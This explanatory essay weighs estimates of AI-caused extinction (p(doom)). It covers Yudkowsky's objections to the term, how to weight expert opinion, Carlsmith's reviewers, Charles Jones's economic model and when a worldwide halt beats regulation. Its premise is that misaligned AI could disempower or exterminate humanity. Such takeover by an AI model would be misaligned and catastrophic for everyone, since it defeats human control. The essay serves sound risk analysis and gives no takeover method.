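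Both examples share a weakness with MIRI's lottery comparison, which is that they count possible outcomes without accounting for how likely each one is. A reader objected that there could be far more ways for things to go badly than well and still hardly any chance that they will go badly. Pilots also don't stop at a random place. In 1989 a United Airlines crew in nearly the situation described used the throttles to steer to an airport, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived the crash landing. The general principle is still sound, since a person can be very unsure of the details and rightly sure of the outcome. It allows a figure above 90 percent, but justifying that figure still requires showing that nearly all the likely paths end in extinction.

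The second dispute is about whose opinions to include. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a LessWrong post that quotes and discusses his complaints about the term, argues that deferring to mainstream AI experts is silly because many of them have clearly paid little attention to the arguments. Averaging with careless judges can make an estimate worse. Suppose a careful judge is typically wrong by one unit and a careless one by three, and their errors are unrelated. A simple average of the two is typically wrong by about 1.6 units, so the careful judge would do better alone. But giving the careless judge a weight of 10 percent reduces the error to about 0.95, the lowest possible, so even a poor opinion deserves some weight unless it repeats the errors of the better one.

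Each side thinks the other is careless. One way to avoid that dispute is to count only people who have clearly studied the argument for danger. The twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report had all done so, and their estimates had a median of about 3 percent and a mean of about 17 percent. Those estimates are for disempowerment by 2070 and allow for policy responses, so they do not settle whether MIRI's conditional figure is right. But they do show that someone can study the case closely and remain unconvinced. Counting only people who have studied it would still leave the average well below 90 percent.

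Yudkowsky has a deeper objection, quoted by a contributor to the LessWrong discussion. He says that however doomed a world is, many people in it will claim that it isn't. If such claims are equally likely in doomed and safe worlds, hearing them shouldn't change our estimate. This reasoning is valid, but if the argument for doom is as strong as he thinks, we should expect less disagreement among well-informed people. Suppose there was a 70 percent chance that most of them would reject a figure above 90 percent in a doomed world, and a 95 percent chance in a safe one. Their rejection would then lower an estimate of 99 percent only to 98.6 percent.

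The result is so small because the calculation takes the 99 percent as given. Disagreement among informed people also suggests that an argument one of them finds conclusive may contain a mistake that others can see. That lowers trust in the model, and in the earlier table, a fall in trust from 90 to 80 percent removed nine points. Someone who wants to stay above 90 percent therefore has to explain why the informed people who disagree are wrong, not just point out that many others haven't studied the subject.

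### Would a different number change the decision?

Yudkowsky himself wishes people would stop exchanging p(doom) figures. He gives five reasons in the post:

- A useful probability has to depend on what people do.
- Two people can give the same number for very different reasons.
- Forcing a rough intuition into a number can distort it.
- Most people have no training in expressing beliefs as probabilities.
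- The number has become a badge of identity, something like an astrological sign.

Yudkowsky also denies that he was trying to state an absolute probability in his "Death With Dignity" post, which others read as giving humanity no chance. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

That question would reveal more about what someone thinks is wrong, but several readers of the post found it unclear. They asked whose policy he meant, and how much risk could remain before he would consider extinction prevented. Answering the second question requires a probability, because no policy removes the risk completely. One commenter who works on preventing takeovers found it most useful to estimate the risk under particular assumptions about misalignment and about what people do to reduce it. This agrees with Yudkowsky's first objection, and a government would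 need estimates of this kind.

For some decisions, 10 percent and 90 percent lead to the same answer. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell compared AI with European nuclear power plants, which have to keep their risk of failure below one in 10 million a year. He said the AI industry was off by a factor of 10 to 50 million. The factor is smaller if the risk from AI is converted to a yearly rate. A 10 percent risk over ten years is then about 100,000 times the nuclear limit and a 90 percent risk is about two million times, so an industry held to that standard could not operate at either level.

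When the stakes are high, uncertainty can justify caution at even lower probabilities. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* makes a deliberately minimal argument for worrying about AI safety, starting from the claim that humanity will build superintelligence sooner or later. *The basic argument for AI safety* adds that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1 percent chance of its arriving within five years. A reader replied that superintelligence is very unlikely to arrive in any particular decade, because there are so many in which it might. That would be a fair starting point if nobody knew anything about the state of AI, but companies are now spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it.

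Economists have tried to calculate how much risk would be worth taking. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones considers a society in which AI raises incomes by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent risk of extinction for each year of use. He assumes that people at first value a year of life at six times their annual consumption. This multiple rises as they get richer, and they should stop using AI when it reaches ten, the ratio of the growth rate to the risk.

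When people should stop depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, they should continue for 40 years. They would end up about 55 times richer, having accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4 percent.

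The table applies the same assumptions to a single decision to build superintelligence. It shows the largest risk of extinction worth accepting, depending on how much richer the survivors would be.

| Value of each further doubling of income | Income doubles | Income rises tenfold | Income rises without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as the one before | 10 percent | 28 percent | Up to nearly 100 percent |
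| Half the one before | 8 percent | 13 percent | 14 percent |
| A quarter of the one before | 6 percent | 8 percent | 8 percent |

A risk of 10 percent is close to the limit in most of these cases, so a small change in the estimate could change the decision. A risk of 90 percent is acceptable only in the most extreme case, in the first row, and only if survivors would become more than 10^23 times richer. A risk of 30 percent is already too high in every other row, so raising the estimate from 30 to 90 percent would usually not change the decision.

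Jones finds that people would accept larger risks if AI also lengthened their lives, because they would then be risking years of life to gain more of them. If AI doubled the time they had left and changed nothing else, they could accept a risk of up to 50 percent. To accept 90 percent, they would need their remaining time to be ten times as long. The table's figures are also based on the assumption that the choice is now or never. If waiting would make superintelligence safer, people should refuse risks that would otherwise be worth taking.

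In *The economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) compare scenarios that range from extinction to abundance. They find that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large investments in AI safety, and that in some cases people would be better off not building such AI systems. So a government does not need a figure near 90 percent to justify spending much more on safety research.

The number matters more when a government has to choose between a moderate measure and a drastic one. Suppose ordinary regulation halves the risk of extinction and sacrifices little, while a worldwide halt removes the risk but gives up so many benefits that the government considers it as bad as a 10 percent risk of extinction. If the risk without any response is 10 percent, regulation lowers it to 5 percent and is the better choice, but if the risk is 90 percent, regulation still leaves 45 percent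 and the halt is much better. The halt becomes the better choice above 20 percent. If regulation removed only a tenth of the risk, as someone who shares MIRI's doubts about national rules might expect, that threshold would fall to about 11 percent.

*Cutting AI safety down to size* speculates that some people give figures above 90 percent because they think only a uniquely dangerous technology could justify intervention. This guess about motives cannot show that the figures are wrong. But its author and Christiano both support intervention without needing a figure that high. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano says he thinks companies should probably slow down now, and continue more slowly until they have the security, oversight and risk management to stop when it matters.
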